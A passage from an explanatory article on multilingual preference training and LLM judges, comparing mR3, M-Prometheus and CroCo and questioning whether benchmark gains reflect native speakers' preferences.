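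GPT-4 supplied the original preferences and also judged the comparisons behind these win rates. The results are therefore good evidence that the method carries GPT-4's English preferences into other languages, but much weaker evidence that speakers of those languages share them. The method also needs an English version of every prompt, which may be hard to write for questions about grammar or local customs.

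### Judges trained on many languages

Another approach is to train a generative reward model on examples in many languages, so that it can judge answers without a matching English prompt. Anugraha and colleagues trained one such model, mR3, on 72 languages. Its training data combines Arena votes and HelpSteer3 judgements with much larger collections on general knowledge and safety, and smaller ones on mathematics and programming. After filtering, the team selected 100,000 of the 441,199 remaining examples. They kept everything from the smaller collections, including both sets of human preferences, and filled the rest of the training set with knowledge and safety questions, giving priority to those that a smaller model usually got wrong.

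mR3 learned by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and verdicts on these 100,000 examples. The team tried presenting the examples in random order, with English first, and by difficulty. Going from the easiest to the hardest gave the best results on HelpSteer3 judgements set aside for testing. They measured difficulty mainly by how consistently the smaller model had judged an example correctly, and then by length. They also tried reinforcement learning, which worked less well.

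mR3 was most accurate when both its instructions and its reasoning were in English, and translating only the instructions cost little. Reasoning in the answer's language improved most with training, and the trained models did better that way on average than their untrained base models did when reasoning in English.

Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated reasoning by mR3 and its base model in their own languages on a scale from 1 to 3. mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the base model. Several of the speakers preferred mR3's reasoning in their own language to reasoning in English. A developer could therefore let the model reason in English when it scores answers for training, and in Japanese when a Japanese speaker needs to check a verdict.

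*M-Prometheus* (2025) introduced an earlier family of open multilingual judges, using a recipe inspired by the English judge Prometheus 2. Anugraha and colleagues describe its training data as 480,000 translated examples in six languages, but *M-Prometheus* refers to "natively multilingual data" and reports that models trained on such data did better than Glider, another open judge. Even if the data were written directly in each language, the judgements may not have come from native speakers. The table compares the two families using Anugraha and colleagues' results.

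| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 7B | 77.5% | 69.7% | 60.1% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, without mR3 training | 77.2% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with mR3 training | 85.4% | 81.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without mR3 training | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, with mR3 training | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |

mR3 did better than M-Prometheus with about a fifth as many examples. A newer base model isn't the whole reason, because the version built on the older Qwen2.5 also scored higher. But mR3 training added less than two points to Qwen3-14B on each test, so the best version owes most of its ability to Qwen's developers. Qwen2.5 even lost about two points on IndoPref, where all the labels come from native speakers, while gaining eight on M-RewardBench, where they come from English. Training can evidently bring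 a judge closer to English labels without bringing it closer to Indonesian readers.

The team also used mR3 to label DPO pairs for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Training on these pairs raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini from 39.1% to 45.2% on m-ArenaHard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts in 23 languages. Labels from NVIDIA's larger multilingual Nemotron judge raised it to 47.0%, although mR3's labels gave slightly better results in English. GPT-4.1 mini also judged these comparisons, and its own answers always came first, a position that language models tend to favour.

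### Training on the policy's own answers

*CroCo* needs no new preference labels in any language because an English-trained classifier ranks the policy's own answers to translated prompts. The policy therefore learns the preferences in the classifier's English training data.

Zhang and colleagues trained their policies either on one language at a time or on seven together. In joint training, a pair could contain answers in different languages, so a score offset could have favoured one language. There was little sign of this in the average scores of EuroLLM's answers, which differed between languages by at most about 0.9 points, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. Each language also appeared about as often among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. But all seven were western European languages, and the largest offsets in the Cambridge study were for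 languages such as Greek, Hebrew and Hindi. A developer who adds such languages could correct the scores for each language or keep both answers in a pair in the same language.

When the chosen and rejected answers are in different languages, the prompt must be in one of them. The researchers tried using the chosen answer's language, using the rejected answer's language, and picking the language at random. The table shows how many points EuroLLM gained or lost on a collection of reading, language and knowledge tests.

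| Test language | Prompt matches chosen answer | Random language | Prompt matches rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

Writing the prompt in the same language as the rejected answer lowered the French score by 4.7 points. If the prompt and the rejected answer are in French and the chosen answer is in German, DPO teaches the policy to answer French users in German, which probably explains the loss. The Italian score rose by even more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this rise to the small number of Italian tests and the wide variation among them, which is also a reason not to rely heavily on the exact French figure.

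Translating the prompts made less difference. On the German, French and Dutch tests, EuroLLM trained only on English pairs scored within half a point of a version trained in the target language. The English pairs worked better for Danish and Spanish but much worse for Italian. On these tests, at least, a developer could get much of the benefit without translating anything.

### Who decides that a method worked

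Most of these gains depend on a language model judge preferring the trained policy's answers. If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, it will score the effects of that bias as improvements. Suppose Danish readers like a policy's old and new answers equally, but because of training, 30 of every 100 new answers have more headings and lists than the old ones. A judge that always prefers the answer with more formatting, and is otherwise evenly split, will choose the new answer in those 30 cases and in half of the other 70, for a win rate of 65%. A second judge with the same bias would give the same result.

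Dang and colleagues deliberately used a judge from a different company. But their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 87.3% of the answers they compared, which could reflect shared preferences as well as good judgement. In the *CroCo* experiments, the Mistral judge gave less favourable results than the Qwen judge, and Zhang and colleagues questioned its multilingual ability because it scored only 78.9% on M-RewardBench. But that benchmark's labels come from English, so it can't show which judge is closer to Danish readers' preferences.

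Tests with fixed answers don't depend on a judge's tastes, but they may measure something other than skill in a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compares test results with ratings from users' votes on Arena. It covers three leading open models, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The table gives the rank correlations across these six versions.

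| Test | Correlation with Arena ratings |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, translated (MT-AIME24) | −0.09 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | −0.26 |
| Translation from English into another language and back | 0.94 |

The mathematics ranking instead correlated at 0.94 with scores on an English mathematics test, and the INCLUDE ranking at 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test. Versions that reasoned at length did much better on both multilingual tests but often no better with users. The comparison covered only six versions of three models, so the negative correlations are compatible with no relationship, and a correlation of 0.94 means that swapping two adjacent versions would make the rankings identical. The result is still a reason not to assume that models with higher scores on these tests serve users better.

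Anugraha and colleagues used the same two fixed-answer tests. Training with mR3 raised their policy's score on INCLUDE from 65.0% to 68.8%, and on the translated mathematics problems from 60.8% to 65.9%. Training with Nemotron raised the scores to 66.1% and 63.4%. But Nemotron gave the better result on m-ArenaHard, whose open-ended prompts are probably closer to everyday use, so a developer's choice of judge would have depended on which tests they used.

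Skorobogat and colleagues propose translating a passage out of English and back as a better test, because a judge only has to compare two English texts. This test is particularly good at revealing languages that a model can barely write. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 22 model versions on their full benchmark, produced acceptable results for 97% of passages that went through several high-resource languages, but only 40% of those that went through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. No other version exceeded 15% on that route. Methods like *CroCo*, which choose among a policy's own answers, are of little use if every answer is that poor.

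The researchers acknowledge that errors in formality can disappear when a text is translated back into English. A Korean text with the wrong level of politeness could therefore pass, although a Korean reader would notice the error immediately. Translation also can't show which of two well-written answers people would prefer.

Native speakers had only a limited part in testing these methods:

| Method | Source of the preferences | Main test of the trained policy | Native speakers' part |
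|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | ChatGPT | Multiple-choice questions | None |
| Dang and colleagues | Cohere's reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | None in judging answers |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with a human check | Wrote and classified the harmful prompts |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4, through UltraFeedback | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | None in the main tests |
| Anugraha and colleagues | Existing labels that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with | GPT-4.1 mini and fixed-answer tests | Rated the judging criteria and reasoning |
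| Zhang and colleagues | English preferences, through a classifier | Qwen and Mistral judges, and fixed-answer tests | None |

For direct transfer, Wu and colleagues asked people to compare the resulting answers, but only in English and Spanish. The 20 native speakers who assessed mR3 rated its explanations and criteria but not the answers of the policy trained with it. A judge model can explain its verdict clearly and correctly in Swahili and still choose an answer that Swahili speakers like less.

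A useful check would need only a few hundred comparisons. With 400 comparisons by Dutch speakers, the margin of error would be about five points, small enough to distinguish the 58.4% win rate that *CroCo* reports for Dutch from an even split. Confirming the 53.8% it reports for Danish would take about 700.
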